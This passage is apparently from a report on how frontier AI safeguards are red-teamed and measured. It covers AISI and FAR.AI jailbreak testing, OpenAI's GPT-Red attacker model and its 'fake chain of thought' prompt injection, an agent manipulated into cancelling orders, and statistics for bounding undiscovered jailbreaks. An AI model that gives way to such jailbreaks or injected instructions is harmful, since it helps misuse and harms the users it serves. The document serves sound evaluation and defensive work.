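Other subjects and systems have much weaker protection. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) of AISI puts the time needed to break safeguards at about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A user who runs an open model can switch off any filter that comes with it.

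More capable models aren't necessarily harder to attack. AISI found, using data from a public competition to attack AI agents, that a model's capability explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attacks (*R*² = 0.097). AISI attributes stronger protection mainly to the money and work developers put into it.

Government testers also get help that a criminal wouldn't. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that the company gave them unprotected models, design documents, lists of known weaknesses and the filters' live scores. The testers found several universal jailbreaks. One used an encoding the filters couldn't detect, which led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards rather than just block that attack.

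AISI's work with OpenAI ran from May 2025 through the release of GPT-5 that August and produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), some of the problems were in the configuration of its products, where harmful material could go in or out without reaching a filter. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated methods to find a universal jailbreak and set off many warnings in the process. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers, so a time-to-jailbreak figure doesn't reflect that an ordinary user would probably have been banned first.

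CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and found two security flaws. CAISI at first thought attackers couldn't use either flaw, but it then combined them with an attack on the AI itself and could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Testing each part separately would probably have missed this attack, because neither flaw was usable without the attack on the AI.

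Automation may make attacks easier again. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

AISI also tested GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from 2026, for help with cyberattacks. Its experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request in the test, including tasks that took the model many steps. OpenAI supplied those requests, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, so the result doesn't cover kinds of misuse that OpenAI hadn't thought of. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

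## How is a red-team test designed to find untested gaps?

AISI's test of GPT-5.5 covered only the kinds of misuse that OpenAI had listed. Every red-team test has limits like this, which its designers set before testing begins. They decide which attacker to imitate, which harms and attack routes to try, how much the testers can see, and what counts as a success.

Developers have no standard method for making these decisions. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them. The closest thing to general instructions is probably the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which recommends that developers take five steps: state what their safeguards must achieve, list the safeguards, gather evidence that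 they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. Red-team tests are part of the third step, where the institute also wants third parties to gather evidence or check the developer's.

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published an unusually detailed explanation of how it tested four models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) report running 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones on each model. They attacked the models through the companies' APIs (the interfaces that programmers use), so the results reflect each model's refusal training together with any filters around it.

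### From a threat model to a list of requests

The first of the five steps turns a rule for users into a requirement for safeguards. For example, a ban on using the model for cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. Testers can check this requirement because a successful attack shows that the safeguards don't meet it. The AI Security Institute also recommends stating which attackers the developer has in mind and any assumptions about them.

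FAR.AI's test assumes an attacker with modest means who buys access like any other customer and knows techniques from research papers, code repositories and online forums. The attacks are all static, meaning that the attacker tries one prepared attack after another without revising any. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. This is a serious omission, since researchers have used adaptive attacks to beat defences that had passed static tests.

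The list of harms covers five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each area has 72 requests. Half state a harmful purpose openly, and the other half are technical requests that should be dangerous whatever the user's reason for asking.

The technical half deals with a weakness in Young's test, where several prompts labelled harmful looked innocent. Timm and colleagues avoided requests that are harmful only because of a stated purpose. For example, removing the purpose from "How do I get a gun to shoot a crowd?" leaves an ordinary question about getting a gun. Two outside specialists then rated each technical request and disagreed most about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous materials often have legitimate uses. As a further check, the team sent the requests to the models without any disguise, and the models refused almost all of those about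 chemistry and explosives.

The test cannot find gaps outside its five areas. Timm and colleagues argue that developers have worked hardest on biological weapons and cyberattacks, so a system with weak safeguards there is probably weak elsewhere too. This seems reasonable, but strong safeguards in these areas don't imply strong ones elsewhere. For example, a filter that blocks every question about nerve agents may have no policy on fraud.

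### Coverage as a grid

Coverage is the share of the possible routes that a set of tests has tried. It is easiest to picture as a grid of routes, harms, channels and languages. Suppose the bakery from the first section tests its filter in English for two secrets, the sourdough recipe and the price it pays for flour:

| Route | Recipe, by chat | Recipe, by e-mail | Flour price, by chat | Flour price, by e-mail |
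|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Blocked | Not tested | Let through | Not tested |
| Role-play | Blocked | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Request spread over several messages | Let through | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The bakery has tested four of the 12 cells, so its coverage is a third. If customers also write in French, the grid doubles and coverage falls to a sixth.

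The position of the blanks matters as well as their number. Nobody has tested e-mail, which is more worrying than six blanks scattered around the table, because that channel may have no filter. Testers can also use the two failures to choose further tests, such as asking for the flour price over several messages.

A real grid is far too large to fill. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques: 23 ways of presenting a request, 21 additions meant to make the model more likely to comply, 17 changes of form and 6 kinds of follow-up message. Attackers often combine techniques, and 67 of them give

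67 × 66 / 2 = 2,211 pairs

67 × 66 × 65 / 6 = 47,905 triples

before counting any harms. The next table multiplies these by the 30 kinds of harm in FAR.AI's technical requests (six in each area), and then by an assumed three channels and ten languages.

| Techniques combined | Combinations | With 30 kinds of harm | With 3 channels and 10 languages as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 67 | 2,010 | 60,300 |
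| Two | 2,211 | 66,330 | 1,989,900 |
| Three | 47,905 | 1,437,150 | 43,114,500 |

FAR.AI excludes combinations that make no sense by allowing only one way of presenting the request, one change of form and one follow-up per attack. This rules out 404 of the 2,211 pairs. But an attack can contain many more than three techniques. Each of the 21 additions can be present or absent, which gives 2²¹ or about 2.1 million sets, and combining these with the 23 ways of presenting a request gives about 48 million attacks. Timm and colleagues put the number of valid attacks at over 100 million when changes of form and follow-ups are included. Their 1,500 attacks are at most 0.0015% of that total.

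This percentage makes the test look worse than it is, because one attack can cover many small combinations. An attack made of eight techniques contains 28 pairs, so a thousand such attacks could try most pairs several times. However, when a system blocks an attack, the testers can't conclude that it would block each of the 28 pairs, because one clumsy technique may have made the whole attack easy to detect. Timm and colleagues found techniques that had no effect or made an attack slightly less likely to work.

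A full grid would still cover only what its designers had listed, so they have to add a row before they can find a new kind of route.

### What the testers can see

Timm and colleagues had roughly the same access as a paying customer. They could send a request and read the answer, which is enough to compare four companies under similar conditions. That access is less useful for fixing weaknesses, since an outsider often can't tell whether a filter blocked the request or the model refused it. The government testers described in the previous section had far more help from Anthropic, including the filters' live scores.

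The AI Security Institute suggests that red teams can attack all the safeguards together or one component at a time. Suppose a filter misses most attacks of some kind, but the model behind it refuses them. A combined test would miss the gap in the filter, which would become dangerous if the developer later put the same filter in front of a model that refused less. Only a test of the filter alone would reveal the gap in advance.

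The institute also distinguishes safeguards that stop harmful use of a system from those that keep attackers out of it. FAR.AI mainly tested the first kind. A result of "no jailbreak found" therefore doesn't reflect any added protection from identity checks, and a successful jailbreak doesn't show that a criminal could keep an account long enough to use the jailbreak.

Greater access can make a test itself dangerous. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic runs some tests with the usual safeguards off, and that it has strengthened its test environments after incidents of its own. It also temporarily stopped many tests that give models internet access.

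### When does an attack count as a success?

FAR.AI counts an attack as a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 75% of the requests in one area, or 54 out of 72. Running every attack on every request would have taken 2.16 million attempts, so Timm and colleagues used three stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests per area and kept it for that area if it worked on at least four. They then tried the remaining attacks on 24 other requests, and those that worked on at least half were tested on all 72.

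The short first stage probably missed few effective attacks. An attack with a true success rate of 75% has about a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four of eight requests. The first stage took 240,000 attempts, a ninth of the full number.

A bigger concern is the grader, a small OpenAI model that scores each answer on how far it complies, how relevant it is and how much of a checklist of harmful details it contains. An attack counts as successful only if all three scores pass. Five members of FAR.AI's red team checked the grader by labelling 600 answers by hand. Its verdicts matched the final human labels on 89% of them. It wrongly passed 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

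These misses make the 75% rule stricter than it looks. If *p* is the true share of requests on which an attack works, and the grader's errors are spread evenly, then

graded success rate = 0.764 × *p* + 0.023 × (1 − *p*)

For the graded rate to reach 75%, *p* has to be about 98%. In biology, the grader missed 20 of 60 successful attacks, so an attack that worked on every request would average only 67% and would usually not count.

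This may help explain why the random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. The estimate is rough, because it comes from 60 answers and the errors may well cluster in certain kinds of answer. The test could also find biological jailbreaks in principle, since the expert-guided attacks produced ten on Grok 4.3, an earlier model. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some jailbreaks but don't think this affects the comparison between models. They are probably right about the ranking, although the result for biology is harder to trust.

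The grader and the people who checked it looked for specific, usable instructions. They did not judge whether the answers were accurate, and a wrong answer can also contain such instructions.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, a post of recommendations published on 13 November 2026, gives similar warnings about AI graders. According to Business Standard's summary, a grader may overlook harmful information, prefer long answers, or favour models from its own developer. It may also mark a harmful answer as safe because the answer contains a warning.

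### Harmless requests as a control

All of FAR.AI's test requests are harmful, so a system that refused everything would get a perfect score. No attack in the test broke Claude Fable 5, but it also sent a user to a weaker model for asking "What is protein?". Its good result may come from accurate filters, a wide safety margin or both, and a test without harmless requests can't show which.

Other leaderboards include both harmful and harmless requests. Scale Labs gives each model one score for producing harmful material and another for refusing harmless requests, but ranks models by the first. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that combines both kinds of error, using four public tests and an adversarial one of its own. A combined score makes ranking easier, but two systems with opposite faults could get the same score.

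Harmless requests from ordinary traffic show how often the filter will block customers by mistake, while harmless questions on the same dangerous subjects show whether it can distinguish them from harmful ones. Testers should also put some harmless requests in the same disguises as the harmful ones. Without that control, Bassani and Sanchez could not have told that the smallest Granite Guardian filters were blocking the fictional scenes themselves.

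The control set also has to be large. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests, a set of 100 will usually contain no errors. A set of 10,000 will contain about ten, which is enough for a rough estimate.

Refusal isn't always the right answer to a sensitive request. Anthropic gives the example of suicide and self-harm, where a model could refuse every question and score well on a refusal test while leaving a person in crisis without help. Filters that can only allow or block are badly suited to such cases, and a test that counts blocks will not show the problem.

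### What random search and an expert found

The results for the four models were very uneven:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost per find, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

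For the two models without a universal jailbreak, Timm and colleagues estimate that finding one with this method would cost more than about $14,000, if one exists.

One experienced red-teamer designed the 500 expert attacks, using techniques with a good record and leaving out those that seemed unlikely to help. On Grok 4.5, 77% of these attacks were universal in at least one area, compared with 6.3% of the random attacks. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert's attacks were also more likely to work in three or more areas.

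The random search was still useful for checking the expert's judgement. It included techniques regardless of their reputation, so Timm and colleagues could compare attacks with and without each one and measure the difference it made. The expert's judgement held up well, as several of the techniques the expert had left out had little or no value.

Across the ten combinations of a vulnerable model and an area, the success rates of the two methods followed nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 means exactly the same order). Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited weak points that random search had already exposed, rather than finding new ones. But the expert had to use the same 67 techniques and spread the attacks evenly over the same 23 ways of presenting a request. An expert free to invent new techniques might have found other weaknesses.

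The costs depend heavily on how FAR.AI defines them. The $58 for Grok 4.5 is the amount spent on random search divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimate what it would cost an attacker to find just one. This attacker tries each candidate on eight requests, tests the promising ones on 103, and stops at the first that passes:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × redundancy

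The last factor raises the cost when many of the successful attacks are near-copies of each other. Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, one candidate in ten passes the short test, one in 50 finally works, and the redundancy factor is 2. An average candidate then needs 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts, and the total is 0.05 × 17.5 × 50 × 2 = $87.50. (These figures are invented.)

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists $24 as the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in the area of cyberattacks, apparently using the simple average. The second method gives $206. Cyber is Grok's cheapest area to break by the first method, but it costs about twice as much as chemistry by the second. Both methods rank the models in the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than any single price. Neither price includes the cost of building FAR.AI's tools.

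A newer model isn't necessarily harder to break. The expert found ten biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but the newer model had at least as many universal jailbreaks as the older one in each of the other four areas.

FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which defines common attack techniques, and combinations of them, that a model should withstand. It requires only defences that other developers already use, so a model that fails has a weakness its developer could probably have fixed. Passing is much weaker evidence that a model is safe. FAR.AI describes the leaderboard as "a floor, not a clean bill of health" and says it deliberately held some attacks back.

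Holding attacks back makes sense because the leaderboard will become less useful for finding gaps as developers prepare for it. FAR.AI shared an unredacted report with the companies before publication, so a better score next year could mean that a system has become more secure in general, or only that its developer has trained it on these 67 techniques.

### Looking outside the list

Open contests bring in people who don't share the designers' assumptions. In August 2025 OpenAI ran one with a $500,000 prize pool for its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download. *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* (Weedon, 2025) explains that participants had to find vulnerabilities nobody had already identified. They had three weeks, and the rules rewarded those who shared their tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2025).

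After its CAISI unit helped analyse a large contest on hijacking AI agents, NIST described contests as a unique way to assess security under pressure from attackers. But entrants tend to look for what wins prizes. In Anthropic's public demonstration, they attacked eight set questions about chemical weapons, so they could discover new forms of attack but not a harm that Anthropic had overlooked. OpenAI's contest gave entrants more freedom to look for overlooked harms, but it tested models rather than the filters around a commercial product.

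Specialists can work for longer and on material that a company can't show the public. Davies describes a team at AISI that has spent two years finding new attacks on the leading companies' systems and helping to fix the weaknesses it finds. There are few such specialists, and their experience also shapes which attacks they try.

Subject specialists can help with a different kind of gap. Anthropic wants to involve biologists, psychologists and political scientists, who may know little about jailbreaks but can recognise a realistic harm that is missing from the list.

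Programs can try far more attacks than people can. If a program earns a reward only for success, however, it may find one attack that works and keep producing slight variations of it. A designer can add a reward for variety:

reward = success − *λ* × similarity to earlier attacks

where *λ* sets how much variety matters. The program will then look for attacks that differ according to the chosen measure of similarity. Timm and colleagues use one such measure to discount near-copies: the number of techniques two attacks share, divided by the number that appear in either. If two attacks have four techniques each and share three, their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. A program using this measure would get no credit for trying a new harm or a new language with the same techniques, so it could miss those gaps while appearing to search widely.

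### GPT-Red

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack other models. The paper is mainly about prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that a model will read. GPT-Red therefore tests whether models obey the wrong person, which is a different problem from whether a filter recognises dangerous content.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red, the attacker, by self-play against defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward for making a defender fail. Defenders earned theirs for both resisting the attack and finishing their original task, so they couldn't win by refusing everything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. Each practice scenario had its own threat model that defined what the attacker controlled and what counted as a success.

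OpenAI then gave GPT-Red scenarios it had not trained on, taken from a 2025 contest. It succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. However, OpenAI ran the comparison itself on an internal copy of the contest, and a program can presumably make many more attempts than a person. In another test, GPT-Red practised on a simulated vending-machine agent and then attacked the real one in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

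An early version of GPT-Red also found what OpenAI calls a new class of attack, the "fake chain of thought". A chain of thought is the set of notes a model writes while it works on a problem, and the attack passes off outside text as part of those notes. It succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and, after training, less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

The claim to novelty is less clear. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports that outside researchers had come up with a very similar attack at around the same time, as part of a winning entry in OpenAI's August 2025 contest. OpenAI replied that GPT-Red had found its version before the researchers first described theirs in a blog post, and it updated its paper to acknowledge their work. Outsiders can't easily check who was first. Either way, two very different methods led to the same gap, which suggests that a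 real attacker could have found it too.

Training against GPT-Red made OpenAI's models much more resistant, but how much more depends on which attacks OpenAI counts. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. MIT Technology Review reports that when OpenAI tried some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks, fewer than 23% worked against GPT-5.6, down from over 90% against GPT-5. The 0.05% figure is an average over many attempts, while the 23% figure covers a selection of the best attacks, which a determined attacker would also use.

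GPT-Red is weak at using images and at attacks that need a back-and-forth conversation, which people handle easily. OpenAI still employs human red-teamers, and sometimes has GPT-Red generate all the variations of an attack that a person has found.

### The same models in a different order

A test's design can also change which system appears safest. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 models for Cisco, which sells AI security. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and ran 6,986 attacks in conversations, where the attacker could react to the model's answers. They say the results measure the models themselves, without the filters and standing instructions of a finished product.

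| Model | Successful attacks, single message | Successful attacks, several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same failure rate on single messages, but GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often in conversations. Three Amazon models did comparatively better in conversations. One of them, Nova 2 Lite, had a fairly high failure rate on single messages but the lowest of all 15 models in conversations, at 7.9%.

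Nova 2 Lite's lead over Claude Opus 4.5 may be due to chance. The models faced an average of about 466 attacks each in conversations, which gives a margin of error of two to three points for these two. The larger shifts, such as Gemini's 55 points, are far too big to be due to chance.

It is less certain that the extra messages caused the shifts. The single prompts and the conversations were separate sets of attacks, so they could differ in subject and difficulty, like Young's old and new prompts. Conley and Chang say their comparison isn't meant to show cause. To isolate the effect of conversation, a tester would have to make the same request as a single prompt and through a conversation.

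Turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode made almost as much difference as the type of test. Without it, the model failed against 88.3% of the attacks in conversations, and with it, the failure rate fell by nearly 45 points. FAR.AI ran its final tests at high reasoning settings, which generally make a model harder to jailbreak, so a customer who chooses a faster setting may get weaker protection than the leaderboard suggests.

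Chang told Help Net Security that guardrails reduce the risk in a finished product but don't eliminate it. Cisco's figures don't show how large the reduction is, which probably depends on whether the filter sees the whole conversation.

Anthropic also warns against relying on single-prompt tests. According to Business Standard, its example is a user who asks for help finding a partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question looks harmless, but over the conversation the user's purpose turns out to be a romance scam. Anthropic recommends having one AI model play the user and react to the tested model's answers, and failing the tested model if any answer is inappropriate.

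This rule also changes the score. If a model has a 2% chance of failing at each message, independently of the others, its chance of failing somewhere in a five-message conversation is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

so its failure rate rises almost fivefold even if the user never becomes more persistent. Longer conversations raise it further. Testers who compare two systems therefore need to use conversations of the same length, or report failures per message as well. Simulated users make this harder because they react differently each time, so a fair comparison needs many runs. A fixed script gives every system the same test, but it cannot follow up on an answer that reveals a weakness.

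## What does a test that finds nothing prove?

FAR.AI ran 1,000 random attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of them was a universal jailbreak. Universal jailbreaks may still exist, but the result limits how common they can be among attacks of the kind FAR.AI tried. Statisticians calculate the limit with the "rule of three".

### The rule of three

Let *p* be the share of all possible attacks that work, and suppose that testers pick *n* of them at random. Each attack fails with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that every one fails is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the luckier a system has to be to get through the test. To find the largest plausible *p*, set that chance to 5% and solve:

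(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. After 1,000 failures, *p* is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. This means that if 0.3% or more of the attacks worked, a test of 1,000 attacks would find nothing at most one time in 20. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million failures in a row.

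A rate of 0.3% can still mean many attacks. FAR.AI drew its sample from more than 100 million valid combinations of techniques. If 100,000 out of 100 million were universal jailbreaks, a random test of 1,000 combinations would miss all of them 37% of the time. Even with 300,000, it would miss them all about 5% of the time.

FAR.AI's cost estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol also comes from this rule. Timm and colleagues say they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. That claim is too strong, because their formula gives an average cost, not a minimum. If 0.3% of attacks work, an attacker who picks them at random needs about 333 tries on average, but has a 9% chance of finding one that works in the first 33, for about a tenth of the average cost.

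The rule also assumes that testers recognise every successful attack. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to 0.6%. FAR.AI's grader misses some successes, but nobody has measured how many it misses on the best-defended models. The team checked 100 answers each from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 by hand and, after a review, counted no successful attacks among them, so those answers could not be used to measure a miss rate. The measured rates all come from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3.

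### What FAR.AI's zero did not cover

The 0.3% applies to further attacks drawn in the same way from the same 67 techniques. It doesn't bound how often an expert could succeed with those techniques, and on Gemini 3.1 Pro the expert did far better than random search.

The expert's 500 attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol also failed, which by the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3/500, or 0.6%, on the success rate. But one person chose those attacks, so they aren't a random sample of what experts in general would try. Neither figure covers adaptive attacks or techniques missing from the list. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, makes a suitably narrow claim, that the two strongest models "held against the specific attacks we ran."

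Other testers did break GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, reports that AISI had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing so far. Some kept working throughout long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. AISI often needed only hours to develop a jailbreak, and the model seemed to keep its hacking skills while jailbroken. FAR.AI tested the model the following week and found nothing.

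AISI worked with OpenAI over several rounds, reporting jailbreaks and then testing the improved system, while FAR.AI used static attacks. AISI could also read the exact policy, the filter's reasoning and its live verdicts, whereas FAR.AI had only a customer's access.

The system had changed too. OpenAI says that by launch it had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, so FAR.AI may have found nothing partly because of those fixes. The two results are therefore compatible. AISI still expected further red-teaming to find similar jailbreaks. (This is OpenAI's account of the tests, and AISI's blog has no separate post about them.)

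On 3 August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that a universal jailbreak had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, probably referring to AISI's finding. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and co-wrote its test report, evidently didn't take the report's result as proof that the model was secure.

GPT-5.5 followed the same pattern. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in it either, but they tested it after AISI had broken it and OpenAI had updated the model's safeguards.

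### Estimating what nobody has found

Once testers have some successes, the pattern of those successes can help them estimate how much they have missed. Suppose they have 60 successful attacks, sorted by type, and 9 of these are the only example of their type. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next success will be of a new type:

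9/60 = 15%

Nine of the 60 attacks are the only ones of their type, so if you remove one attack at random, there is a 15% chance that the other 59 don't include its type.

This is a forecast for the same testers working in the same way. If they all learned from one online forum, they might find the same six types of attack ten times each. No type would appear just once, so the estimate would be zero. That could be correct for these testers, but an attacker who has never seen the forum might find a new type on the first day. The estimate also depends on how finely the testers sort their attacks. Putting all the rare types into one "other" category would lower the estimate without making the filter any safer.

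Another method, capture–recapture, comes from ecology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them, release them and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Two red teams that work separately can do something similar. Say that the first team finds 12 routes past a filter and the second finds 10, with 4 routes on both lists. The second team has found a third of the first team's routes. If it has also found a third of all the routes, then

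total = 12 × 10 / 4 = 30

The teams have found 18 different routes (12 + 10 − 4), so about 12 are still unseen. This estimate is rough because three shared routes instead of four would have given an estimated total of 40, and five would have given 24.

Suppose that the teams trained together and share 8 routes instead of 4. The estimated total falls to 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. The teams have found 14 routes, so only one seems to be missing, even if there are really 30. The more alike the testers are, the more complete their search appears. Easy routes also make the search appear more complete, because almost any team will find them.

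FAR.AI's expert and its random search used the same list of techniques, so their agreement is weak evidence that few other vulnerabilities exist.

Neither method helps with GPT-5.6 Sol, because FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks to sort or compare. Both formulas become 0/0.

### Small chances, many attempts

A weakness can be rare enough for a test to miss and still appear in use. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

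P(at least one success in *n* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, a tester who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers who make 3,000 attempts between them have a 95% chance.

Repeating the same request may be enough, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. They took one answer to each request with the randomness switched off, then 10,000 answers with it on:

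| Model | Requests answered harmfully, one answer | Requests answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase could come from grading errors, which add up in the same way. A grader that wrongly flags one refusal in 10,000 has about a 63% chance of making at least one such error in a batch of 10,000 refusals.

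Those models had no filters around them, but filtered systems can also respond differently to the same request. Timm and colleagues found that the companies' systems sometimes blocked a request before the model answered and sometimes let the identical request through. When they sent each of their 360 harmful requests ten times without a disguise, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a harmful answer to one of them, a technical request about cyberattacks. But an attacker on a commercial service can't repeat requests indefinitely, because the company may restrict or ban the account.

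The formula also assumes that every request has the same chance of success. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) lets this chance vary, and treats attempts on many requests separately from repeated attempts on one. If every request has a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, at least one of 1,000 attempts on a single request will succeed 63% of the time. If one request in ten has a 1% chance and the others have none, the average is still 0.1%, but at least one of 1,000 attempts on a randomly chosen request will succeed only about 10% of the time.

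### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to predict failures that a test is too small to catch. They measure the probability that each request will produce a harmful answer, which may be above zero even if the model refuses every time they try that request. They then focus on the riskiest requests, since a larger set of requests will usually contain riskier ones.

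This increase often follows a regular pattern. If *p*(*n*) is the probability for the riskiest of *n* requests, then −log *p*(*n*) shrinks by about the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. In this invented example, the factor is 0.75:

| Requests | −log₁₀ *p* | Highest probability of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% | Forecast |
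| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten riskiest requests in a test. They tried this method on requests about 19 chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the risk of the riskiest one among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. In 34% of cases it was too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because measuring the probability of any harmful answer takes far more computation.

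A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a developer can still use the forecast to anticipate a problem that hasn't appeared yet. The forecast doesn't cover new attack routes, because the method assumes that future requests will come from the same source as the test requests and that attackers won't adapt. Jones and colleagues also checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, while chatbots handle billions of requests a day.

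Later work has made small probabilities easier to measure. Angell and colleagues alter a model's activations so that it gives harmful answers more often. They then give each harmful answer a weight according to how likely the original model was to produce it. Suppose that 100 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and that the original model was 2,000 times less likely to give each of them. The estimate for the original model is

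(100/500) × (1/2,000) = 1/10,000

This takes 10 to 20 times fewer answers than sampling the original model directly. It requires access to the model's internals, so a developer could use it but an ordinary customer could not.

The resulting figure depends heavily on the exact request. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) studied prompts that make a model use excessive computing resources, and its estimates also varied substantially with the set of prompts used.

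OpenAI makes a more direct forecast for ordinary traffic. It takes old conversations with GPT-5.5, has GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last answer, and counts how many of the new answers break OpenAI's rules. It predicted about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns. When OpenAI checked the method on GPT-5.5's own traffic, the predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.2, and by more for rarer categories. The forecast would not cover a jailbreak that nobody had used in those conversations.

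### Security theatre or a safety case?

Researchers disagree about how much this testing proves. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues put the sceptical view in the title of a 2024 paper, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* Security theatre is any measure that makes people feel safer without protecting them.

A company can announce that testers attacked its filter for thousands of hours and found no universal jailbreak, without stating which routes they tried, what access they had or what counted as success. Outsiders then can't tell whether the filter was strong or the test was weak.

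Secrecy makes this worse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers grade reported jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished rules, and have an incentive to play them down. Participants in OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes also sign confidentiality agreements that cover their findings. If companies can keep successful attacks quiet and advertise the tests that found nothing, the public record will make filters look stronger than they are. (Both writers have a stake in the matter. Barton-Cooper has reported a jailbreak and received only an automatic reply, and Gleave's organisation tests models for developers.)

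Clymer and colleagues argue, by contrast, that test results can support a safety case, which AISI defines as "a structured argument that an AI system is safe" in a particular setting. AISI published their example of a safety case for misuse safeguards in May 2025.

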